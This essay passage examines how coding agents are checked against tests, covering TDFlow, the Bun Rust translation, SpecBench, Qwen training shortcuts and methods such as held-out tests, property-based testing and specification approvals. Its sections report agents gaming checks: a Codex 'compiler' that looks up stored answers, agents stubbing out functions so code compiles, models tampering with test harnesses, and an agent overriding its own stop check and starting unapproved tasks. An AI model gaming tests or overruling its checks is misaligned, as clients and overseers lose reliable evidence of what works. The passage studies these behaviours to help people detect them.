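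Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of a written spec may come from thinking before delegating. Several of their interviewees said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they had not yet decided. If so, a developer who planned carefully and then typed a good prompt might do just as well without a spec file.

A proposed experiment would test whether the benefit of a spec comes from writing it or from giving it to the agent. Some developers would write a spec and share it with the agent, others would write one and withhold it, and a third group would write none. If the developers who withheld their specs did as well as those who shared them, and both did better than the third group, the benefit would come from writing the spec. If those who shared their specs did better than those who withheld them, the agent would be benefiting from the document. Whatever the result,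 a spec might be worth keeping for a colleague who has to change the software a year later, but the experiment would have to run much longer to measure that.

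## Coding agents that work against a test suite

Developers who check an agent's code with tests can also let the agent run the tests while it works. The agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the code, repeating these steps until every test passes.

Suppose the client asks for a module that must "add 20% tax, rounded to the penny", and supplies a test that uses an invoice with three lines of £1.11 each and expects 67p in tax. The agent's first version rounds the tax on each line, so the test fails with a message that the result was 66 instead of 67. The agent then rounds only the total tax and the test passes, although nobody told it to round the total rather than each line. If the test had used a single-line invoice, the agent would have stopped at its first version.

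The loop works best when a thorough test suite already exists. The agent works from the failing tests, and nothing prompts it to look for faults they don't reveal.

Long before AI, some programmers wrote a test for each feature before writing its code, a practice called test-driven development. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of it. In one, four teams at IBM and Microsoft had up to 90% fewer defects per line of code but took up to 35% longer. In the other, an experiment with 24 professional engineers, those who wrote tests first took 16% longer, and their code did 18% better on independent tests. Han and colleagues hoped to recover that time by having people write the tests and agents write the code.

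### Tests by people and tests by agents

TDFlow divides the work of writing and debugging patches among several agents with narrow jobs. One agent reads the failing tests and the project's code, then proposes a patch. The system applies the patch and runs all the tests. For each test that fails, another agent examines the program with a debugger and writes a report on the cause. The first agent uses these reports to write its next patch. If no patch passes all the tests within ten rounds, the system submits the one that passes the most new tests without breaking anything that worked before.

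Han and colleagues ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 writing the patches. In one version of the experiment, TDFlow worked from the benchmark's own human-written tests. In the other, it worked from tests that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote from each problem's description.

| Tests the agent worked from | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 94.3% | $1.01 |
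| Written by an agent | 68.0% | $4.12 |

Many of the agent's tests were invalid. A valid test for a bug should fail on the original code and pass after the correct fix. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the problems for which all the agent's tests were valid, close to its rate with human-written tests. Han and colleagues conclude that passing tests is nearly solved and that writing them is the main remaining obstacle.

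That conclusion is probably too strong. An agent is more likely to write valid tests for a problem that is simple or well described, and such problems are also easier to fix. The human-written tests also had an unfair advantage, because they decided the final score and SWE-bench normally hides them from the agent. OpenAI's audits found that some of these tests require names or functions that the description never mentions. An agent that can read the tests can find them, so part of the 26-point difference may come from missing information in the descriptions.

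A client still has good reason to give an agent the acceptance tests, since they may contain details the specification left out. But the client then loses the independent check that hidden tests provide. A score of 94.3% shows that the agent could satisfy tests it had seen, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed.

Han and colleagues also had three engineers look for patches that had passed by gaming the tests, for instance by disabling them or hard-coding the expected results. The engineers found seven in 800 runs, and Han and colleagues counted these as failures. TDFlow blocked some of the easiest ways to game the tests by preventing agents from changing them or looking outside the project's folder. The engineers did not look for patches written in good faith that happened to work only in the tested cases.

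### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

A much larger project, the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, succeeded partly because its tests already existed. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to translate it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

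Bun's original Zig code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner thought that translating the code by hand would take three engineers who knew it well about a year, during which they could do nothing else, so the team would never have attempted it. With agents, he finished in 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

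Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language Bun runs, so the same tests work on both the old and new versions without changes. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The old code was also an unusually complete specification. Sumner told the agents to translate it file by file and keep its design, so they seldom had to guess what the client wanted.

He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He then tried a process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. This worked, so he used it on the remaining files, with about 64 agents running at once.

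None of the translated code worked at first. The agents dealt with about 16,000 compiler errors and then with the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version, a change of just over a million lines, after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were really running.

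The agents needed supervision, and Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the process that had produced the code instead of editing the code by hand. For example, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. That let the code compile but left the work undone. He changed their instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.

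### Faults that Bun's tests missed

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 faults introduced by the translation, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` check runs in every version of a program. The agents translated one into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of the released version. The check contained a step that the development server needed, so a feature for updating web pages during editing worked in the programmers' test version but broke for some users.

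Another fault cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, because the translated code still contained a temporary value. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The test suite had passed despite both faults, presumably because no test had enough files to reach the limit and none used the update feature in the released version.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner, but his question is a good one.

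Part of the answer is that this was a translation, so the tests only had to find where the new version of Bun differed from the old one, not every bug. They could find differences only in the behaviour they covered, and the 19 faults show that they did not cover everything. "Unreviewed" is also a little unfair, since two agents had reviewed each file and Sumner had compared much of the code with the original himself. Still, one person could not have read a million lines closely in that time.

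Later use gives some independent evidence that the new version works. Anthropic has built its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy in July. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Prisma was testing for the kind of fault the translation was meant to fix, so its result is weaker evidence that the rest of Bun still works.

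The stable release took longer than the translation. Sumner first promised it for 7 July, according to announcements collected in Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, but it came out on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). The release also contained many new features, so the translation may not have caused the delay. Piirainen, a long-standing user, also pointed to more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Agents can evidently propose changes to Bun faster than its team can decide on them.

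Bun's next release fixed 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reported another 166 fixes on 10 October. These totals cover issues of all kinds, so they don't show how many faults came from the translation. The October release also included a type checker, which finds certain errors in a program before it runs. The team had translated it from an existing checker, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. Here too, the team had a working program to copy and a large set of tests to check the copy against.

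### SpecBench

A client who wants a new program rarely has 60,000 tests for it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents produce from a specification and a modest set of tests. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops systems for improving code automatically.

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The researchers then run an average of 93 held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

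The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features as a real user would. The specification warns that users will combine them, and the researchers' own solution passes both sets, so the tasks are possible. For a program c, the study defines the gap as

Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_held-out(c),

where each s is the share of tests the program passes. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the held-out tests has a gap of 43 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

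They ran the tasks about 2,000 times with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with models from several other companies. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores.

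Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The line rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). On this line, the kernel's gap would be about 50 points larger than the JSON parser's. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

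This is probably because the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features, just as Conway's communication paths grow faster than the number of people. A client who tests each feature separately therefore checks a smaller share of the combinations as the program grows.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. All of them did about equally well on the visible tests, so a client who switched to a cheaper model might see the same test report and get worse software. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 may have smaller gaps than those in the study.

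### A stored answer sheet and a broken database

In one task, Codex had to write a C compiler. It worked out in advance what each visible test program should print and stored the answers in a table about 2,900 lines long. When the "compiler" received one of those programs, it looked up the answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table.

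The other main example is a SQL database. The agents often wrote separate code for each type of instruction, such as combining a table of employees with a table of departments, grouping rows, or filtering the groups. Each piece passed its own tests. But a query that combined the tables and then grouped employees by department failed, because the grouping code could not find the columns from the second table. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests.

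This resembles the Mars Climate Orbiter failure, where the project never tested two programs together against a known answer. Here, one agent wrote both sides of the interface, and they were still incompatible.

### More visible tests and more attempts

An obvious response to the SQL failure is to make some combined tests visible. Zhao and colleagues did this without changing the held-out tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks.

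The SQL result is less impressive than it sounds, because that task has only 11 held-out tests and 26 points is about three of them. A gap can also shrink without any improvement in the program if the agent fails some of the harder visible tests, and a program that fails every test has no gap. A client should therefore look at the held-out score as well as the gap.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent could have made the features work together but had no reason to try, and help much less when the combinations are difficult for it to get right. In the compiler task, the agent struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests that placed conflicting demands on the code.

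Letting the agent work longer did not reliably help either. The researchers compared three ways of managing repeated attempts. One revised a single program step by step, another did the same but kept the best version so far, and the third could return to promising earlier versions and try something different. None was best for every agent, and the gap remained with all three.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found that the problem grew with more attempts. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of each piece alone, while the hidden score measured how fast an AI model trained when it used the new code. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

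### A C compiler that accepted invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in an earlier Anthropic project. Its developers had checked it with the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs for testing compilers, and Zhao and colleagues report that it passes the whole suite. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests.

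Nearly all the failures occurred because Claude's compiler often accepted invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject. The held-out tests include 61 such programs. One declares the same variable twice, for example, and another passes three values to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks that correct programs give correct results, so the compiler could pass all of it without the developers discovering this weakness.

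The overall score probably overstates how well the compiler does on new tests. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 came from the torture suite, which the compiler's developers had used throughout. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

"Reward hacking" seems too strong a term for what Zhao and colleagues describe that way, because there is no sign that the agent exploited the tests, which did not cover invalid programs. An untested requirement still matters to a client deciding whether to use the software, even if the agent was not gaming the tests.

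### Gaming or limited ability

The same objection applies to most of SpecBench's results. Combining features is harder than getting each one to work, so an honest but mediocre programmer would also do better on the visible tests. The evidence often points to limited ability, although Zhao and colleagues write that a positive gap reflects an agent gaming its score. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and extra visible tests made little difference on several tasks. When the researchers read a sample of the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common. They describe the SQL failure as not deliberate.

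The compiler task also has a built-in gap. About a fifth of its held-out tests are invalid programs, while its visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers. An agent whose compiler handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would still have a gap of about 20 points.

The study does not compare the agents with human programmers given the same tasks and visible tests. Such a comparison would help, because if the programmers' gaps were as large as the agents', the most likely explanation would be that the two sets of tests differ in difficulty.

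The incentives still matter even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. An agent that stops when the visible tests pass has no reason to work for another hour on how the features fit together, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's supplier neglects whatever the client doesn't measure. The gap is best understood as a measure of how far the visible score overstates the quality of the software. That is enough for a client to decide whether to accept the software, but deciding what to do next also requires knowing the cause, because hiding the tests might stop an agent from storing answers but would not teach it to design a database.

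*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, separates the two explanations more clearly by giving agents tests that contradict the specification. In the invoice example, the specification might require rounding the tax once per invoice, while a test with three lines of £1.11 expects 66p. No program can both follow the specification and pass the test, so a pass can't result from skill alone. But a pass may not always be dishonest, because a reasonable supplier who found such a conflict might assume that the test showed what the client really wanted. The best response would be to point out the conflict and ask the client which to follow.

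### Shortcuts during training

AI companies also use tests to train coding models, rewarding the model when its code passes. Training can therefore strengthen any behaviour that leads to a pass, including cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automated review of a Qwen model's attempts at training tasks, which checked for behaviour that could let the model pass without solving the problem properly. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

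| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code too closely to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the code to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
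| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a below-average pass rate. A model may take shortcuts mainly when it is stuck on a hard problem, so the lower rate doesn't show that the shortcuts were useless. Some of the behaviours can also be innocent, since programmers often read a project's history to understand its code. The team had already removed some opportunities to cheat, for instance by deleting later changes from the history and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it.

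Retrieving a finished solution was rare but had the highest pass rate, so training could easily make it more common. The team's results on three versions of SWE-bench suggest that successful cheating had become a serious problem. Before the team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for the model's behaviour, the model solved 40.22% of tasks cleanly and another 28.57% by hacking.

Other developers may face the same risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which further training with reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for success) raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. A client who buys access to a trained model usually can't see which tests the developer rewarded it for passing, or how closely anyone checked how it passed them.

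## Ways to keep tests closer to intent

A client usually can't see how a company trained its coding model, but it can decide which tests the agent sees, who writes them and what to settle before the agent starts. Some of these choices help the client catch programs that break the specification, which brings T, the set of programs that pass the tests, closer to S, the set that satisfies the specification. Others put more of the client's intent in writing, which brings S closer to U, the set of programs the client would be content with.

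### Keeping some tests back

Held-out tests catch programs that work only on cases the agent has seen, like the compiler that looked up its answers in a table. The client for the invoice module could show the agent 100 of its 220 test invoices and hold back the other 120 until the end. Both groups should include invoices with several lines, because the held-out tests are meant to check whether the agent has followed the rounding rule, not to introduce a new one.

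A client that hides its tests has to take more care to make them fair. If the hidden tests call a function named `price_invoice` and the specification doesn't give that name, correct work will fail, as in some of the tasks OpenAI audited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, describe a way to look for such faults. Their benchmark has 100 tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the agents can't see its acceptance tests. For each task, the researchers ran the tests on a correct program and on another with different code but the same behaviour, which helps to expose tests that accept only one implementation. They also ran the tests on a program that broke a particular requirement, which helps to expose tests that check too little. The tests accepted both correct programs and rejected the faulty one every time, though each faulty program broke only one requirement.

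A held-out test also stops being held out once the client explains why it failed. If the client tells the agent that three lines of £1.13 should come to £4.07, the agent can fit its code to that invoice. The client can instead say only that some invoices with several lines have the wrong tax, or use a new invoice in the next test. Over several rounds, the client will need more new invoices whose totals someone has checked.

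The SpecBench results can't show whether holding tests back leads to better software, because Zhao and colleagues didn't compare clients who do this with clients who don't.

### Tests from a separate author

Holding tests back doesn't help much if the agent that wrote the module also wrote the tests, because it may have misread the specification the same way in both. The client can have another person or agent write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. If the test writer and the coding agent read a requirement differently, a test fails and somebody has to reread the specification.

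Having separate agents write the code and the tests catches more errors when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose one agent writes the invoice module, another writes the tests, and each has a 30% chance of misreading the tax rule and wrongly rounding on each line. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the rule 9% of the time, and the wrong module then passes. They disagree in another 42% of cases, and the tests are wrong in half of those. If the two always make the same mistake, the wrong module passes 30% of the time, as often as it would without the second agent's tests.

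Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes, and two copies of one model probably share even more. A model from another company, or a tester who works from the client's real invoices, should help more than a second copy of the same model with different instructions.

Even a fresh conversation may not help much. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment by Song in which an AI reviewer in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the original session, but its results did not differ significantly from those of a single review in the original session. The separation is also easy to lose by accident. In Abdo and Brom's own workflow, the main agent was supposed to give a separate reviewer only the document's location and stage, but in 39 of 81 recorded calls it added other text, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier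 faults.

### Writing a contract before the tests

An agent that goes straight to writing tests may overlook unusual cases. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) had an agent first write down each function's preconditions, postconditions and undefined cases, much as in Meyer's design by contract. The agent then wrote tests for those conditions.

The Google researchers used 90 bugs that the company's programmers had already fixed. The agent received the repaired code, without its existing tests or any information about the bug, and wrote a new test suite. A suite detected the bug if it passed on the repaired code and at least one test failed on the old code. A second agent with the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) wrote its tests directly. Each agent had five runs per bug.

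| | Tests written directly | Contract first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected in one run | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| Bugs detected within five runs | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| Branch coverage | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| Tokens for all runs | 244 million | 337 million |

The difference after one run could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The five-run result is firmer (p = 0.035), though it rests on 12 bugs that only the contract-writing agent detected and 3 that only the other agent did. Writing contracts took 38% more tokens but looks worthwhile, because three runs with contracts detected slightly more bugs (56.6%) than five direct runs and would use fewer tokens in total (about 202 million, compared with 244 million).

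When a contract included the condition the bug violated, the tests caught the bug in 55% of runs, compared with 19% when the contract left it out. An AI model judged which contracts included the condition. A bug that is easy to describe is probably also easy to test for, so the contract may not account for the whole difference.

The agent wrote its contracts from repaired code, which already behaved correctly. A client who has received the per-line invoice module has no correct code for the agent to read, so the agent might write "round the tax on each line" into the contract and then confirm that the module does so. The method lets a developer correct the contract before the agent writes any tests, but Tufano and colleagues skipped this optional step to keep the comparison simple. Their experiment is therefore evidence that contracts help agents think of more cases, but it provides little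 evidence about whether contracts catch a misread intention.

### Rules checked on random inputs

Property-based testing addresses the small number of inputs in most test suites. Instead of listing invoices and their totals, a tester writes a rule that should hold for every valid invoice, and a tool generates invoices at random to look for one that breaks it. Here is such a test for the invoice module, in Python with the testing library Hypothesis:

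```
@given(lists(integers(0, 10_000_000), min_size=1, max_size=1_000))
def test_tax(lines):
    tax, total = price_invoice(lines)
    assert abs(5 * tax - sum(lines)) <= 2
    assert total == sum(lines) + tax
```

The first line makes the tool generate lists of 1 to 1,000 amounts, within the limits of the interface specification. The last two lines are the postcondition from that specification.

The per-line module always passes on an invoice with one line, but it can fail on an invoice with two. Rounding the tax on one line makes five times the tax differ from the amount by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability if the amounts are random. In 6 of the 25 combinations for two lines, the differences add up to more than 2 or less than −2, so the module fails on 24% of random two-line invoices. The chance that it passes on 20 such invoices is only about 0.4%.

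When the tool finds a failure, it also looks for a simpler one. The smallest invoice that makes the per-line module fail has two lines, of 1p and 2p. The module rounds the tax on each line, 0.2p and 0.4p, down to zero, while the correct tax on the 3p total is 0.6p, which rounds to 1p. A clerk can judge that example far more easily than an invoice with 700 lines.

Property-based testing is older than coding agents. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) cites a 2000 paper by Claessen and Hughes on QuickCheck, a tool that tests Haskell programs with random inputs. Someone has to think of the rules that the tests check, but agents can now do much of that work.

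*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) evaluated an agent on ten programs, including compilers and databases. The agent took most of its rules from the documentation and found 65 new bugs that the programs' maintainers confirmed. Most of the bugs it reported were wrong results, which a tool that only detects crashes (a fuzzer) would miss. Fuzzers still reached more of the code in the compilers and in the database PostgreSQL. One fuzzer found 23 compiler crashes and the agent found 4, with no overlap, so a client with a large program has reason to use both.

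Rules taken from the documentation can't reveal errors in it. Some rules were also hard to test because the program's output didn't show whether it had followed them.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers every possible invoice, not just thousands of random ones. The developer writes the specification in a language such as Dafny or Verus, and a program called a verifier checks a mathematical argument that the code always satisfies the specification.

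Language models can now write many of these proofs. Lahiri reports that the VeriStruct system verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. Another system, 3DGen, turned written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a compiler then generated provably correct programs for reading those formats. Most of the research he surveys used benchmark problems, and he lists software with side effects, concurrency or complex dependencies as a future challenge.

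A client can also have the program check formal conditions while it runs, which requires no proof. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of hundreds of real bugs from Java projects.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the client's specification requires rounding on each line, a verifier will accept the module that returns £3.99 for the three-line invoice and reject the one the client wants.

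Lahiri recommends testing the specification itself, which the client can do before anyone writes the code. The specification should accept answers known to be right and reject altered versions of them. The invoice module's postcondition passes this check for three lines of £1.11. A looser rule that only required the tax to be within a penny of the exact figure would fail, because it would accept both 66p and 67p. In one evaluation, such checks found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with copy-and-paste errors.

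A verifier can also prove properties of the specification itself, such as that it allows only one result for each input. For any sum, exactly one whole number of pence satisfies the invoice module's postcondition, so any two modules that satisfy it charge the same tax. Trying to prove the same property of the specification for shared elements would have exposed its flaw, which was that an empty list could satisfy it.

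Even so, someone at the client has to say that 67p is the right answer. A specification can allow only one answer and still be wrong. The client that records discounts as negative lines, for example, could end up with a module that is fully proven to meet its specification but rejects the client's invoices.

### Running the old program beside the new one

Comparing the new program with an old one, as Queensland could have done with LATTICE, can expose rules that nobody wrote down. The client then has to sort the differences into changes it asked for, faults in the old program and faults in the new one. A single change in how tax is rounded might alter thousands of invoices, so it makes sense to group the differences by cause before asking the accounts department about them.

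The Bun translation shows that a variant of this method can work on a large program, but it was one project without a control group, and its tests missed 19 faults. Lahiri cites more systematic early work on translating code between languages, in which a model first described in words what the old code did. Using this description to guide the translation made it significantly more correct.

This method can't check features that the old program lacked.

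### Criteria and approvals

People can catch a wrong or incomplete specification by reviewing and approving it, along with its acceptance criteria, before the agent starts coding. Abdo and Brom built a workflow for Claude Code around such approvals. The agent records the decision about what to build, then writes a specification, a plan and a task list, and the user approves each document before the next stage. A separate agent checks each document for a fixed list of defects. The main agent then gives each task to another agent, which may change only the files listed in the task. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that wasn't declared in any task.

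Abdo and Brom studied the records of nine pieces of work, with 288 completed tasks, from seven of their own projects. Five of the nine produced a book, a research dossier or a paper instead of software. Reviewers' reports survived for 20 documents. The first review reported at least one blocking problem in 15 of these, including every specification. The most common blocking problems were technical claims without proof (15 mentions), subjective acceptance criteria (11) and checks that nobody could run as written (9). For example, "the module handles discounts correctly" would be a subjective criterion, whereas a tester could check that "a £10.00 line with a £1.00 discount has £1.80 of tax". Nobody confirmed how many of the reported problems were real.

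The file checks were less effective. The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work in only four cases. Six of the 11 involved a cloud-storage program, and one came from an agent carrying out a task. Once, the main agent recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change it to a pass, but the script edited the wrong row. Like the committee in Queensland, the agent could waive its own criterion. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run these checks so that the agent can't overrule them, but they haven't tried it.

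Approval also fails if the agent misunderstands the answer. During work on a textbook, the main agent asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them. They asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", and the agent took this as permission to replace the figures. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent started them within two minutes. The authors later had the change reversed.

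The study had no control condition, so it can't show that the approvals or checks prevented any mistakes. Its authors designed the workflow and were its only users, and they had Claude Code analyse the logs.

A narrower measure, stating what the agent must leave alone, has better evidence behind it. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, Claude Code ran the GLM-4.6 model on 76 pairs of tasks. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was authorised and what was out of scope, but it did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

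### Questions before coding

Clients often don't know what a request leaves out until someone asks. In SWE-Clar, an agent receives an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client any number of questions, and then writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. Li and colleagues compared how two models performed with different amounts of information.

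| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request and supplied files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to the agent's questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions helped both models a great deal, but they regained only about half to three-fifths of the performance they had lost because of the missing information. Scores without questions were very low partly because the tests required exact details, such as how to start the program and what its output should look like, which no agent could reliably guess. The best of the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

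The researchers also quizzed each agent about the requirements, in a separate run so that the quiz couldn't give it hints for the coding. Depending on the model, agents answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that were hidden at first but that the client had then fully explained. When an agent's answer was correct, its software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong. So it seems worth having the agent restate the requirements before it starts coding, and correcting any it has misunderstood.

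The simulated client knew all the requirements, and a second agent running the same model checked its replies. Real clients are less prepared. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, some requirements emerged only after the first request. On average, 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation's timespan, so an agent that asked questions only at the start could have missed many of the others.

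Revealing requirements gradually also causes problems. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user started with incomplete instructions, then added requirements and commented on the agent's work. This roughly halved the strongest models' success rates on the same tasks. As the comments accumulated, the agents forgot requirements and introduced new bugs, so asking better questions would not have been enough on its own.

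Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from SWE-bench Verified problems, which reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. When they let AI models ask a simulated user questions first, the results often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew. A small model they trained to ask useful questions matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

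They also found that questions about visible behaviour were more likely to have an answer in the original problem description than questions about a program's internal state. The invoice client can probably say whether three lines of £1.11 should come to £3.99 or £4.00, even if it would struggle to say at which stage the module should round.

### Examples that separate the candidates

A research tool called TiCoder finds such examples automatically. A language model writes several versions of a function and several possible tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every version. If P versions pass a test and F versions fail it, the test's score is

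min(P, F) / max(P, F).

TiCoder picks the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks the user whether the test's expected result is right. It then discards the versions that conflict with the answer.

Suppose a model writes five invoice modules, three that round tax on each line and two that round it once on the total. All five return 22p of tax on a single line of £1.11, so a test of that invoice scores 0. A test that expects 67p on three such lines passes on two modules and fails on three, so it scores two-thirds. If the client approves this test, only the two modules that round once remain. But if all five modules had rounded on each line, no test would have separated them, and TiCoder would have had no basis for checking rounding with the client.

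Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 people. Each person did three short tasks, and in each they had to find the one correct function among five. In one task they had only the description and the functions. In another they first approved or rejected two tests, and in the third they first supplied the expected results of two tests. If they answered correctly about the tests, TiCoder's approach removed one or two of the functions.

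| | Correct | Average time | Reported mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approving or rejecting tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplying expected results | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental effort. The other differences from working without tests could be due to chance.

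People made more mistakes when they had to work out the answers themselves than when they judged proposed ones. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been proposed.

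Wrong proposals are common. In an earlier paper on TiCoder, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test the tool proposed matched the intended behaviour in 61% of problems on one benchmark and 73% on another.

The experiment had only 15 participants, and the researchers chose tasks and tests that would expose some of the bugs. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine were academics. The participants also worked from the researchers' descriptions rather than their own intentions.

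Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a larger trial on two benchmarks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one benchmark, a single approval question raised GPT-4's success rate from 67% to 82%. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 46 percentage points after five questions, but the gains listed in the paper for seven models average about 33 points, even when the simulated user also corrected the expected results.

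It is less clear how many tests a person should review. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing two approaches, asking the developer a few targeted questions and having them approve every test. Each question interrupts the developer, but a test that nobody reviews may have the wrong expected result.

### Old methods and cheap rework

Outsourcing clients already used many of these methods. Queensland hired an outside firm to test its payroll, TopCoder's contestants asked the client questions, and public contracts set acceptance criteria. Held-out tests are harder to include in a contract. Under the UK government's schedule, for instance, the supplier writes the tests and their expected results. A firm whose payment depends on a test has good reason to want to see it first, but this doesn't apply to a coding agent, which doesn't need to be paid.

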